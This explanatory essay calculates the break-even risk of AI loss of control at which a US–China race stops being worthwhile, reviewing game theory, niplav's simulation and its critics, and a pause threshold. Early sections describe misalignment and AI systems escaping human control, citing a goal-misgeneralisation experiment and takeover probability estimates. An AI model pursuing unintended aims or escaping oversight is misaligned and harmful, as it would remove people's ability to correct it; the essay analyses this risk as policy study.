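# The Break-Even Risk of Misalignment in an AI Race

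## The question and the basic calculation

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build an AI system more capable than any human being. The competitors may be companies or states, but most writing on the subject considers what the United States should do, with China as its rival. Supporters of racing fear that the rival will win if their own side stops, while opponents fear that their side will win with a system it cannot control, in which case everyone would lose, including the winner.

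A government may fear both a rival's victory and an uncontrollable AI system. Even if the uncontrollable system might be worse, whether to race depends on how likely each outcome is. The government should race if the risk of losing control is small enough, but not if it is large enough. The break-even risk is the probability of losing control at which racing and not racing are worth the same. Published estimates differ widely, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the rival would do and how bad its victory would be.

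### What each side is afraid of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for what the leading AI companies want to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with over 100 expert contributors, defines it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would be well beyond the best people at nearly every intellectual task. People in this debate often blur the two because many expect the step between them to be short. They expect this because an AGI could do AI research, and a company with one AGI could run many copies of it.

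Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for racing in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage, enough to dominate every rival. He thinks a lead of one to three years could make a war as lopsided as the Gulf War, in which, by his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. A dictator with that kind of power could police his own people with perfectly obedient machines and never face another coup or uprising. Aschenbrenner concludes that "the United States must win" and warns, "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all." He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", since any state that took the technology seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might mean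 falling behind for good. He also takes the danger of the technology itself seriously. He wants a lead of about two years partly so that the United States can use some of that time for safety, which he thinks a close race would not allow.

The opposing fear begins with misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. Even careful developers can produce a misaligned system, because they train modern AI systems instead of writing in their aims by hand, and so cannot fully predict what aims a system will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour throughout training, so the researchers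 could not have told from that behaviour which of the two the agent had learned.

Loss of control means that a superhuman AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. The safety report uses a slightly broader definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. Under that definition, AI systems escape all human control, and people can regain it only at enormous cost or not at all. The paper adds that such outcomes need not all end in extinction. They range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and they last indefinitely if nobody can regain control. Any single number for "loss of control" is therefore an average over quite different futures.

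According to the safety report, such a scenario requires an AI system able to undermine human control, with a propensity to do so, in a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity. The report gives no probability and tells policymakers to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found only "weak plausibility" for these scenarios, though it recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could enable them. However, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher.

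This disagreement is a good reason to calculate the break-even risk separately, because that figure does not depend on how likely loss of control is. Two people who put that probability at 2% and 60% can still agree on the level at which racing stops being worthwhile. If they do, they know that they disagree mainly about the technology and little about China.

### A common scale

The usual way to compare two gambles is by their expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 30% chance of paying 100 and a 70% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 30. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the same kind of probability-weighted average, taken over the utilities of its possible outcomes. The utility of an outcome measures how much someone prefers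 it to the alternatives. The outcomes of an AI race are not sums of money, so the first step is to assign numbers to them.

Two of the values can be chosen freely, just as the Celsius scale sets the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100 by convention. Let loss of control have value 0 and one's own safe victory have value 1, where "safe" means that the winner's system does what its makers intended. The other two outcomes that matter here are measured on this scale. The rival's safe victory has value v, and a world in which neither side builds the system has value n.

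Someone who sets v at 0.8 is indifferent between the rival's safe victory for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of their own side's safe victory and a 20% chance of losing control. v is close to 1 for someone who thinks the rival would govern the future nearly as well as their own country, and close to 0 for someone who thinks life under the rival would be barely better than no human future at all. It is negative for someone who would rather see humanity lose control to a machine than see the rival rule forever. These are all judgements from one side's point of view, and the rival has its own scale, with its own victory at 1.

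Most people do not think in these units, but other scales are easy to convert. Suppose someone counts the present world, in which nobody builds anything, as 0, winning as a gain of 1, and loss of control as a loss of 9, a ratio that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses as an illustration. Adding 9 to each number and dividing by 10 puts loss of control at 0, the present world at 0.9, and winning at 1. The conversion changes no decision, because it shifts and rescales every option's payoff in the same way. It also works for models with payoffs in money, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the winner collects a prize if the system is aligned and a catastrophe costs everyone if it is not.

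### The break-even formula

Take a state that is sure to win if it races. Let p be the probability that it then loses control of what it has built. Racing has two possible results: a safe victory, worth 1, with probability 1 − p, and loss of control, worth 0, with probability p. The expected value is

value of racing = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

Now suppose the state steps back. Let b be the probability that the rival builds the system anyway. If it does, the rival too may lose control, and the probability of that is r. Loss of control is worth 0 whoever causes it, since an AI that nobody can stop is no better for having come out of a foreign laboratory. So a world in which the rival builds is worth v with probability 1 − r and 0 with probability r, which comes to v·(1 − r). With the remaining probability, 1 − b, nobody builds and the world is worth n. Putting the branches together gives

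value of stepping back = b·v·(1 − r) + (1 − b)·n.

The break-even risk, p*, is the value of p that makes the two sides equal. Set 1 − p* equal to the line above and rearrange:

p* = 1 − b·v·(1 − r) − (1 − b)·n.

Racing has the higher expected value if p is below p*, and stepping back does if p is above it. Published models find their thresholds the same way, usually with more elaborate math. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets the expected utility of a moratorium equal to that of racing and solves for the point of indifference, separately for the leading country and the country behind.

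The formula treats winning as certain, a simplification that favours racing. A state that expects to win only with probability w gets w·(1 − p) from racing, plus a term for the races it loses, in which the rival either wins safely or loses control.

Advocates of racing usually have in mind a case where the rival will certainly build the system, so b = 1 and the term with n drops out. If the rival also has a 15% chance of losing control once it has no competitor, then r = 0.15 and p* = 1 − 0.85·v. In this case, p* depends only on how bad the rival's victory would be.

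For someone with v = 0.8, the threshold is 1 − 0.68, or 32%. He should race if he thinks his own side's chance of losing control is lower than that, and otherwise cede (step back while the rival continues). With v = 0.2 the threshold rises to 83%, so he should race even if he expects an 80% chance of losing control. At v = 0, where the rival's victory is exactly as bad as losing control, the threshold is 100%, because racing offers at least some chance of a good outcome and ceding offers none. If v is negative, the formula gives a value above 100%, such as 117% for v = −0.2, which means that no risk of losing control is high enough to justify ceding.

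At the opposite extreme, v = 1, the person does not care who wins as long as the winner keeps control. The threshold is then 15%, equal to the rival's own risk, because all that matters to him is which laboratory is less likely to lose control.

These verdicts are only as good as the method of weighting outcomes by probability, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility calls expected utility the prevailing theory of rational choice and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. All four arise here. If extinction is infinitely bad, its value does not fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest difference in the chance of extinction decides the choice. If there is no rate of exchange between political freedom and human survival, v does not exist. If p can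 only be estimated as somewhere between 5% and 40%, a threshold of 32% does not determine which option is better.

At v = 0.8 and p = 32%, racing offers a 68% chance of the best outcome and a 32% chance of loss of control, while ceding offers an 85% chance of something worth 0.8 and a 15% chance of loss of control. Both have an expected value of 0.68. A cautious decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worst case will prefer ceding, so their threshold is below 32%. I think the calculation is still useful because people have to state v to use it, and most of the argument about racing consists of strong feelings about v that nobody has written down.

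### What "not racing" means

The calculation so far assumes that the rival builds the system whatever one's own side does. People who say "we should not race" often assume something else, which changes the threshold. The next step is to keep v at 0.8 and consider what could happen if the United States stepped back.

- China builds the system anyway, at the same pace and with the same 15% risk of losing control. The break-even risk is 32%, as before.
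- China still builds it, but slows down because nobody is chasing it and spends the extra time on safety. Suppose that its risk of losing control falls to 5%. Stepping back is now worth 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the break-even risk is 24%.
- China stops as well, and neither side builds. This is a mutual pause. Now b = 0, the formula shrinks to 1 − n, and with n = 0.9 the break-even risk is 10%.

Nobody deciding today knows which of these would happen, so b represents the probability that the rival builds. If there are even odds that the rival builds at full speed or that nobody builds, then b = 0.5. With r back at 15% and n at 0.9, stepping back is worth 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.79, and the break-even risk falls from 32% to 21%. This is the midpoint of 32% and 10% because the threshold under uncertainty is always the average of the threshold for a rival who builds and the threshold for a mutual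 pause, weighted by b.

| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | Break-even risk if the rival surely builds (b = 1) | Break-even risk at even odds (b = 0.5, n = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 46.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 55% |
| −0.2 | none | 63.5% |

The bottom row is surprising. A person who would rather lose control to a machine than live under the rival should keep building at any level of risk if the rival is certain to build. But if the rival has an even chance of stopping too, the same person, with the same opinion of the rival, should step back once the risk passes about 64%, because the even chance of a world worth 0.9 outweighs the even chance of one they dread.

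Two people can therefore quote different break-even figures without disagreeing. Suppose both put the risk of losing control at 20% and accept v = 0.8 and n = 0.9. One says "race" because 20% is below 32%, the break-even risk when the alternative is ceding. The other says "stop" because 20% is above 10%, the break-even risk when the alternative is a mutual pause. Something like this happens in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which answers a commentator named Hunter Ash. Ash holds that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", assuming a rival who builds in secret and wins. The essay replies that a far lower probability is enough to make an agreement attractive if the rival keeps it.

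### Three ideas from game theory

In the formula, b is a fixed number, like the chance of rain. But the rival also makes decisions, which may depend on what it expects the other side to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, and the published models of the race use three of its ideas.

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own move. It can still be bad for every player. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation wanted to know whether real people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium, so in 1950 they had two colleagues play the same game a hundred times in a row.

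The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a bad equilibrium. The police hold two accomplices in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and do worse than if they had stayed silent. In general, each player ranks the outcomes from best to worst as cheating a partner who cooperates, cooperating together, cheating each other, and cooperating with a cheat. Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race this way. Each country in the model cares about its capability relative to the other's, so one that pauses alone to work on safety loses security, and both end up cutting their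 safety effort to the minimum.

The stag hunt changes that ranking only by making mutual cooperation better than cheating a partner who cooperates. In the story, which comes from Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium because neither hunter would give up 4 for 3, and hunting hares separately is another because a hunter who switched to the stag alone would get nothing. Both prefer the stag, but they may still miss it for lack of trust. A hunter who has no idea what his partner will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he takes the hare.

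Whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the same quantities as the break-even risk. If the rival has stopped, a state gets 1 − p by building alone and n by keeping the pause. When 1 − p is larger, the state does better by breaking the pause, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When n is larger, it does better by keeping the pause, and the race is a stag hunt, provided that each side would still rather race than cede if the other were racing. With n = 0.9, the change comes at a risk of 10%, the threshold for a mutual pause. Below that risk, a treaty needs penalties to hold, while above it each side mainly needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

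## A simulation of a race between the United States and China

Applying the break-even formula to a real decision requires choosing numbers and defending them. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* (niplav, 2024) does this for the United States. It compares racing China to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, with ceding the race. The pseudonymous author expected ceding to be better, but racing came out slightly ahead.

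niplav wrote the post out of frustration with a common kind of argument. One person wants to pause because AI might disempower humanity, and another answers that China would then get there first. Neither gives a number, so neither can show that one danger outweighs the other. The post is a dialogue in which the supporter of a pause finally does the calculation.

The method is a Monte Carlo simulation, which handles quantities that nobody knows exactly. For each quantity, the modeller gives a range and states how likely each part of it is. A computer picks a number at random from each range according to those likelihoods, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the expected value, and their spread shows how uncertain the outcome is.

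In one run, for example, niplav's program might pick 2034 for the American system and 2037 for the Chinese one, so the United States wins. It might then pick 8% for the American risk of losing control and 1.1 for the value of an American victory. That run is worth 0.92 × 1.1, or about 1.01. The program did 100,000 runs.

### The inputs

niplav put extinction at 0 and a multinational project at 1. In such a project, a single international body would have the exclusive right to build the system and would face no time pressure. The risk in each scenario is the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's future potential, and it plays the part of loss of control in the break-even formula.

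| Scenario | Average risk | Average value if safe | Centres of the two date ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins the race | 10% | 0.95 | 2035 and 2060 |
| China wins the race | 20% | 0.8 | 2036 and 2061 |
| China builds unopposed | 15% | 0.85 | 2040 and 2065 |
| A multinational project builds | 2% | 1 | 2055 and 2080 |

Dividing these values by 0.95 puts them on the common scale, where a safe Chinese victory is worth 0.84 after a race and 0.89 without one, and the multinational project is worth 1.05. The rest of the calculation is easier to follow on niplav's own scale.

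The simulation draws each arrival date from one of two bell curves, using the earlier curve 70% of the time and the later one 30% of the time. The earlier curve has a standard deviation of 5 years, so about two thirds of its dates fall within 5 years of its centre. The later one has a standard deviation of 20 years. niplav chose these curves to match a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 put the median year in which transformative AI becomes affordable at 2052 and later moved it to 2037. In the race, China is one year behind the United States. China takes four years longer if nobody is chasing it, and the multinational project takes twenty years longer than a racing United States.

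niplav chose the 10% risk for the United States to reflect a typical reader's view rather than niplav's own. China's risk is higher because the alignment problem seems to get less attention there, and because discussion of AI in East Asia often centres on whether machines are conscious. niplav did not go above 20%, mainly because success seemed to depend more on the difficulty of the problem than on the effort put into it. Two other reasons were that China's government could act more coherently than the American one on a warning its leader believed, and that its schools favour science and engineering, which may help officials tell a real solution from a false one. Without a race, China would have more time for alignment, so its risk falls to 15%.

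The values for a Chinese victory are high because niplav thinks that extinction is probably very bad and that all governments would fall well short of the best possible future. In niplav's view, Americans in charge of such a system might also seize power, the winner's nationality may matter little in the long run, and ordinary life in China is not that bad. The value is slightly higher without a race because China would have more time to reflect, consult its people and undo an attempt to seize power.

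### The results

Racing had an average value of 0.754 and ceding 0.722. The medians were further apart, at 0.777 and 0.708. (The post prints the racing figures under the label for ceding, but a later printout confirms that they belong to racing.) The results for ceding also varied more, with a variance of 0.161 against 0.123 for racing.

Neither option has the better outcome at every percentile. niplav noted that ceding produces more futures that are better than the multinational project, while both options produce about the same number that are worse than extinction. The model includes futures worse than extinction because its bell curve for a Chinese victory in a race, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has about 5% of its area below zero.

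niplav then considered a United States that gives up the race and tries to persuade China to join a multinational project, for instance by showing it experiments in which AI systems become misaligned. If the attempt fails, China builds unopposed. With a 10% chance of success, the average was 0.748, just short of racing. With a 20% chance it was 0.774, which beats racing. The dialogue's sceptic says that 10% doesn't sound crazy to him but that 20% is too high to be believable.

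The totals leave out that ceding delays transformative AI by a few years, so people would spend more time in the present world before everything changes or they die. Whether that is good depends on how life after transformative AI compares with life now. niplav expected it to be far better on average, but was unsure, because the invention of farming may have made life worse for the people who lived through it.

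### Checking the result by hand

The arithmetic from here on is not in niplav's post, so readers should check it. The expected values can be calculated without a simulation because the program draws each risk and each value independently, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. Skewed curves, which the sceptic in the dialogue prefers to bell curves, would therefore give the same expected values if they had the same averages.

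The only quantity that takes some work is the chance that the United States wins. The program draws the two countries' dates separately, and a one-year lead counts for little between curves that are 5 and 20 years wide. Adding up the four combinations of early and late curves gives the United States a 53% chance of arriving first. The expected values are then

value of racing = 0.53 × 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.75,

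value of ceding = 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

Both agree with the printed averages. Replacing 0.90 with 1 − p and setting the two lines equal gives a break-even risk for the United States of about 16%. The verdict flips if the American risk is above that instead of 10%.

If the United States were certain to win, the break-even risk would be about 24%. It is lower here because the United States has a 47% chance of losing if it races, and a Chinese victory is worse with a race than without one. A race raises China's misalignment risk from 15% to 20% and lowers the value of a safe Chinese victory from 0.85 to 0.8.

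On the same numbers, the overall chance of catastrophe is 14.7% with a race (0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 20%) and 15% if the United States cedes. These risks are almost equal, so racing comes out ahead mainly because it gives the United States a chance to win, and an American victory is assumed to be worth more than a Chinese one.

The main question for supporters of racing is how much a Chinese victory is worth, and most of them would put it far below 0.8. If it is worth 0.2 with or without a race, racing is worth 0.53 and ceding 0.17, and the American break-even risk rises to about 81%.

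The multinational project also has an exact threshold. Ceding is worth 0.72 and the project 0.98, so persuasion that succeeds with probability q is worth 0.72 + 0.26q. This equals the value of racing when q is 12 to 13%. niplav's figure of 20% is the first value they tried that worked. The lower threshold matters to the sceptic in the dialogue because 12% is much closer to the chance he finds plausible than to the one he rejects.

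### Whether China would slow down

Michael Dickens, who commented on the post, had made a rough, unpublished model of the same kind a few weeks earlier in Squiggle, a programming language for such estimates. Not racing came out better in his model, and he "had to really contort the parameter values" to reverse that result. He warned that he had not thought much about how he built the model, so it might contain unfair assumptions. His model is weak evidence by itself because he gave no inputs, but he also disputed two parts of niplav's model.

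Dickens first objected to the model's assumption that China always builds the system if the United States doesn't race. He thought each side goes faster when the other does, so China might well slow down if the United States did. niplav had allowed for some of this by giving an unopposed China four more years and a lower risk, but agreed that the model left out cases in between, where the United States moves more slowly but is still likely to arrive first, or slows down in a way that makes China slow down too. niplav did not know how to model these cases. Dickens suggested adding a single number for the chance that the United States wins without racing.

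To test his suggestion, suppose that an American victory without a race is as good and as risky as one with a race. This is a cautious assumption, since niplav ranked victory without a race higher. An American victory is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, against 0.72 for an unopposed Chinese project. Not racing is worth as much as racing if the United States still has a 24% chance of arriving first, which does not seem high for a country that starts ahead and only slows down.

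Dickens also disagreed about the risks. He thought that racing is very bad for safety and that American leaders were not doing a good job. China without a race would therefore probably be less likely to lose control than the United States in one, though he called this debatable. The verdict would change even if an unopposed China had the same 10% risk as a racing United States, because ceding would be worth 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, slightly more than racing. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) also found it disturbingly likely that alignment research would not succeed before superintelligent AI arrives, and considered policy work more promising.

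Another commenter made a similar objection more bluntly, accusing niplav of assuming the conclusion. The commenter argued that a race does little harm if success at alignment depends little on effort, because the main harm of a race is that it rewards whoever spends least on alignment. niplav answered that the inputs do make effort matter. The risk falls by five percentage points when China builds without a race, and it is only 2% for a multinational project, compared with 10% for a racing United States. niplav conceded that it may have been a mistake to feature the claim about effort so prominently.

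This reply is right about the multinational project but weaker about the choice between racing and ceding. Racing would lose its advantage over ceding if the absence of a race lowered China's risk by nine points, to about 11%, instead of by five. The post's only support for five over nine is the author's intuition that effort makes little difference.

### Who would get there first

A technical objection to the arrival dates makes a larger difference. The simulation draws the two countries' dates independently, but they should not be independent, because the difficulty of building transformative AI is the same for both. As a result, the simulation often pairs a world in which it is easy for the United States with one in which it is hard for China. niplav acknowledged in the post that this makes the gap between the two arrivals larger than the lead would be in a real race.

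A commenter proposed a better model, in which China's date is the American date plus one year, give or take about a year. niplav later made China's date depend on the American one and reported that the values "didn't change perceptibly". This is hard to reconcile with the averages if the new model followed the commenter's proposal. With a lead of one year and a standard deviation of one year, the United States wins 84% of the time instead of 53%. Racing is then worth 0.82, and its advantage over ceding rises from 0.03 to 0.10. The American break-even risk rises from 16% to 22%, and the multinational project needs a 38% chance of success. For the values to change as little as niplav reported, China's date would need far more noise than the commenter proposed.

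The correction strengthens the case for racing, as would a larger American lead. One commenter thought China's hardware would leave it further behind if transformative AI needs much more computing power than today's systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts total American computing power at ten times China's, and says the ratio is growing.

But a large lead also makes a third option more attractive, in which the United States uses some of its lead to work on safety instead of racing as fast as it can. niplav agreed and thought that a wider gap and earlier dates might change the answer. These changes could not do so in the existing model, where a wider gap only makes the United States more likely to win. The model would also need an option to go slower and still win.

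With the original 53% chance of winning, reducing the American risk of misalignment by one percentage point adds about 0.005 to the value of racing, while reducing the chance of winning by one point subtracts about 0.002. The United States should therefore accept a two-point drop in its chance of winning to reduce its own risk by one point.

The gap between the dates matters more than the dates. The forecasts have moved since 2024. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that can automate coding to before late 2029. Moving every date in the simulation earlier by the same number of years would not change the comparison, because the two countries would still arrive in the same order.

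### The missing game theory

The simulation assigns a probability to everything China might do, but China never chooses its actions in response to an American offer or threat. One commenter considered this the biggest omission. The commenter argued that if both governments would prefer slow development to a race, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and holding the other side's behaviour fixed gives the wrong answer.

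Others replied that this proves less than it seems to. A state that cares only about its own payoff can still do better by cooperating if its rival answers each move in kind. In theory, however, if both sides know which round is the last, both cheat in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Knowing that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Cooperation can survive if, as one commenter pointed out, the chance of another round never falls too low, which is a strong assumption. Another commenter doubted that real governments reason this way, and noted that a government that expects its rival to reciprocate may do well to cooperate anyway.

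niplav agreed that the game theory was missing and regretted it, but did not know how to put it into numbers. Small changes in the payoffs can change which outcomes are stable, so a more elaborate model might be no more reliable. A related warning comes from *counter considerations on ai arms races*. Being better off than China at the end of a race is not the same as being better off than if the United States had chosen another strategy, and an arms race can leave both sides worse off. niplav's calculation does compare strategies, as it should, but with a rival whose responses the author had settled in advance.

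An advocate of an international project objected that he did not want any country to stop while its opponent continued. He thought that stopping alone would be politically impossible and might make a treaty less likely, since China would have less reason to negotiate if it faced no competition. He thought the United States could race and ask for an international project at the same time. niplav replied that the post was aimed at people who favour stopping alone, and admitted to having thought such people were more common among supporters of a pause.

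This objection removes the 12 to 13% threshold, which depends on the assumption that the United States has ceded if a proposal fails. If it can go back to racing instead, failure is worth 0.75 and success 0.98, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. This could change only if the attempt itself did harm, for example by losing time or producing an agreement on which China secretly cheats.

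niplav sketched a new model along these lines with four outcomes: both sides keep an agreement, China secretly breaks it, the United States secretly breaks it, or they never reach one and race. The author never filled in the numbers, but the original inputs suffice for a rough version. Suppose that a China that cheats always gets there first, with the 20% risk and the 0.8 value of a Chinese victory in a race. That outcome is worth 0.64. An agreement that China keeps is worth 0.98. Signing is then better than racing unless the chance of Chinese cheating is above about 66%.

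The likelihood of cheating depends on whether anyone could detect it. One commenter expected that governments could track the supply of AI chips, and that a shared project would control nearly all of them. niplav had doubts, because someone might discover methods that need fewer or different chips, and a cheater might train parts of a system across many scattered computers. Another commenter's ideal policy did not rely on an agreement. The United States would openly refrain from building the system and threaten conventional military escalation if China continued, though he thought this was unlikely to be politically feasible.

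### The author's own risk estimates

One reader thought that so many arbitrary choices made it futile to use numbers here, and that people might as well just rank the outcomes. niplav answered that a decision requires probabilities as well as a ranking. The check by hand supports this reply, because it reduces the comparison of racing and ceding to seven numbers (three risks, three values and a chance of winning). Dickens could say which of them he rejected, and a reader can see what follows from that.

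The reader's ranking for the most pessimistic people also fits into the model. They would give the value 0 to every future in which one country builds the system, because they expect it to kill everyone no matter which country builds it. Racing and ceding are therefore both worth 0. A multinational project is worth between 0 and 0.2, and stopping all development is worth more than 0.2. A commenter confirmed that this was essentially his view.

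niplav was closer to the pessimists than the inputs suggest. In a footnote the author put the American risk at about 55% instead of 10%. In reply to Dickens they gave an overall risk of about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45% without one. These numbers reverse the post's conclusion. With a 60% risk for whoever wins the race, a 45% risk for an unopposed China, and the original values, racing is worth 0.35 and ceding 0.47. Racing would come out ahead only if a safe Chinese victory were worth less than about 0.56, instead of the 0.8 and 0.85 in the post.

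The table shows how this change and the others each affect the result when made separately to the original inputs. The last column assumes that the United States cedes if its proposal for a multinational project fails.

| Change to the inputs | Value of racing | Value of ceding | Break-even US risk | Break-even chance of a multinational project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 16% | 12% |
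| The US is certain to win the race | 0.86 | 0.72 | 24% | 51% |
| China is a year behind, give or take a year | 0.82 | 0.72 | 22% | 38% |
| An unopposed China has a 10% risk | 0.75 | 0.77 | 8% | 0% |
| A safe Chinese victory is worth 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 81% | 44% |
| Risk is 60% with a race, 45% without | 0.35 | 0.47 | 37% | 0% |

The comparison depends more on how much risk a race adds than on the overall level of risk. With niplav's values, a safe outcome is worth 0.88 on average after a race and 0.85 after ceding, a difference of about 3%. So if ceding carries a 15% risk, racing can raise it only to about 18% before ceding becomes the better choice, and if ceding carries a 45% risk, only to about 47%. The race adds nothing to the overall risk in niplav's published inputs, but about 15 percentage points in the author's private estimates.

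## The threshold when the rival would also stop

niplav's simulation gives the United States no way to stop together with China and wait. The nearest option is a joint project, which still builds the system. The break-even risk for a mutual pause is 1 − n, with n the value of a world in which neither side builds. An essay, a RAND report and a paper on AI chips each contain a threshold for an agreement between rivals, and most of their figures are far below those for ceding.

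### The nuclear comparison

Hunter Ash, who put the threshold "well north of 50%", calls himself about as far from an AI safety advocate as anyone can be. He accepts the advocates' fears only to argue that a pause would fail anyway. He thinks their only real precedent for a pause is nuclear weapons. A state can build those without firing them, and the threat of retaliation keeps everyone from firing first. But if AI is as dangerous as its critics believe, Ash says, building the system is the same as firing it, so a state that keeps its promise not to build has nothing to retaliate with. If its rival builds in secret and keeps control of the system, the rival wins.

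Vaughn Papenhausen, the philosophy teacher who wrote *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, answers by separating two nuclear games, one about building the weapons and one about using them. In his illustration of the first, a state loses 1 by building but can then take 2 from a rival that has not built. A state that builds alone gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1, and if neither does, nothing changes. Each side is better off building whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

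In the second game, both sides already have weapons that would survive an attack. If the other side holds back, a state that strikes suffers retaliation and gets −2, while one that also holds back gets 0. If the other side strikes, striking as well is better (−4 rather than −5) because it destroys some of the enemy's missiles. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt.

Papenhausen argues that the AI race resembles the second game. The risk of losing control deters a builder the way retaliation deters an attacker. Ash is right that a state without an AI system cannot punish a rival that builds one. But the rival may prefer not to build if its own system would put it in enough danger.

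### Deriving the threshold

Let the present world, in which neither side builds, count as 0. A safe victory is a gain of W and a catastrophe is a loss of D. A state that builds while the other keeps the pause wins safely with probability 1 − p and causes a catastrophe with probability p, so it expects

(1 − p)·W − p·D.

Keeping the pause gives it 0. The two are equal when

p* = W / (W + D).

Each side would break a pause that the other was keeping if the risk of catastrophe were below p*, but not if it were above. If a catastrophe is as bad as a victory is good, the threshold is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1%. Papenhausen considers nine a conservative ratio, because a catastrophe means the permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. On the common scale, the present world is worth D / (W + D), so p* is the same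 threshold as 1 − n.

By the same formula, someone who puts the risk at p should want to keep the pause if D is more than (1 − p)/p times W. That threshold is 19 times W at a risk of 5%, nine times at 10% and four times at 20%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading AI researchers give odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% should therefore prefer a pause that the rival keeps if they think a catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as a victory would be good.

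The formula leaves out the harm of losing to the rival because a state deciding whether to break a pause that its rival is keeping cannot lose the race. If it keeps the pause, neither state builds, and if it breaks the pause, it builds alone. Ash's argument depends on how terrible losing would be, but that matters only when the rival builds.

The table shows all four outcomes for one side, with W = 1 and D = 9. As in Papenhausen, a loss is as bad as a victory is good (−1), and each side has an even chance if both race.

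| What the two sides do | Value at a 5% risk | Value at a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk, building is better whether the rival pauses (0.5 against 0) or builds (−0.45 against −1.4), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a state does best to keep the pause if the rival keeps it. But if the rival builds, building too gives −1.8 instead of −2.6. The catastrophe is equally likely in both cases, so the only difference is that a state that also builds has a chance of winning.

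Papenhausen's assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good has no effect on p*, but it does affect what states prefer at very low risks. If losing is only half as bad, an open race has a positive expected value at any risk below about 3%, so both sides prefer it to a pause. With the original payoffs, a favourite with an 80% chance of winning prefers an open race to a pause at any risk below about 6%, so no treaty would attract it, even one it trusted completely. Between 6% and 10%, it would prefer a pause to a race but would cheat if it could.

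### How much a win is worth

The result depends entirely on the ratio of D to W, which a commenter on the essay questioned. He wrote that a catastrophe "just kills everyone", whereas the winner of the race might get to use every resource humanity could ever reach to serve its own values. On some views of the future, W could then be as large as D or larger, which would put the threshold at 50% or above and vindicate Ash's number.

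The commenter first dismissed his own objection because people in power do not reason like utilitarians, who add up value across everyone who will ever live. He then noticed that this could also favour racing, since a leader who thinks mainly of himself might see a fast victory as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Papenhausen replied that government officials are not thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be. The commenter expected officials to start thinking about it at about the same time as they start taking extinction seriously, since both follow from believing that superintelligence is possible.

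This exchange shows that W and D depend on who is deciding. An older leader who cares only about his own life has little to lose from a catastrophe and much to gain from a cure for ageing. Most citizens have more years to lose, and many have children. If officials come to think like this commenter, their threshold could be several times higher than that of the people they govern.

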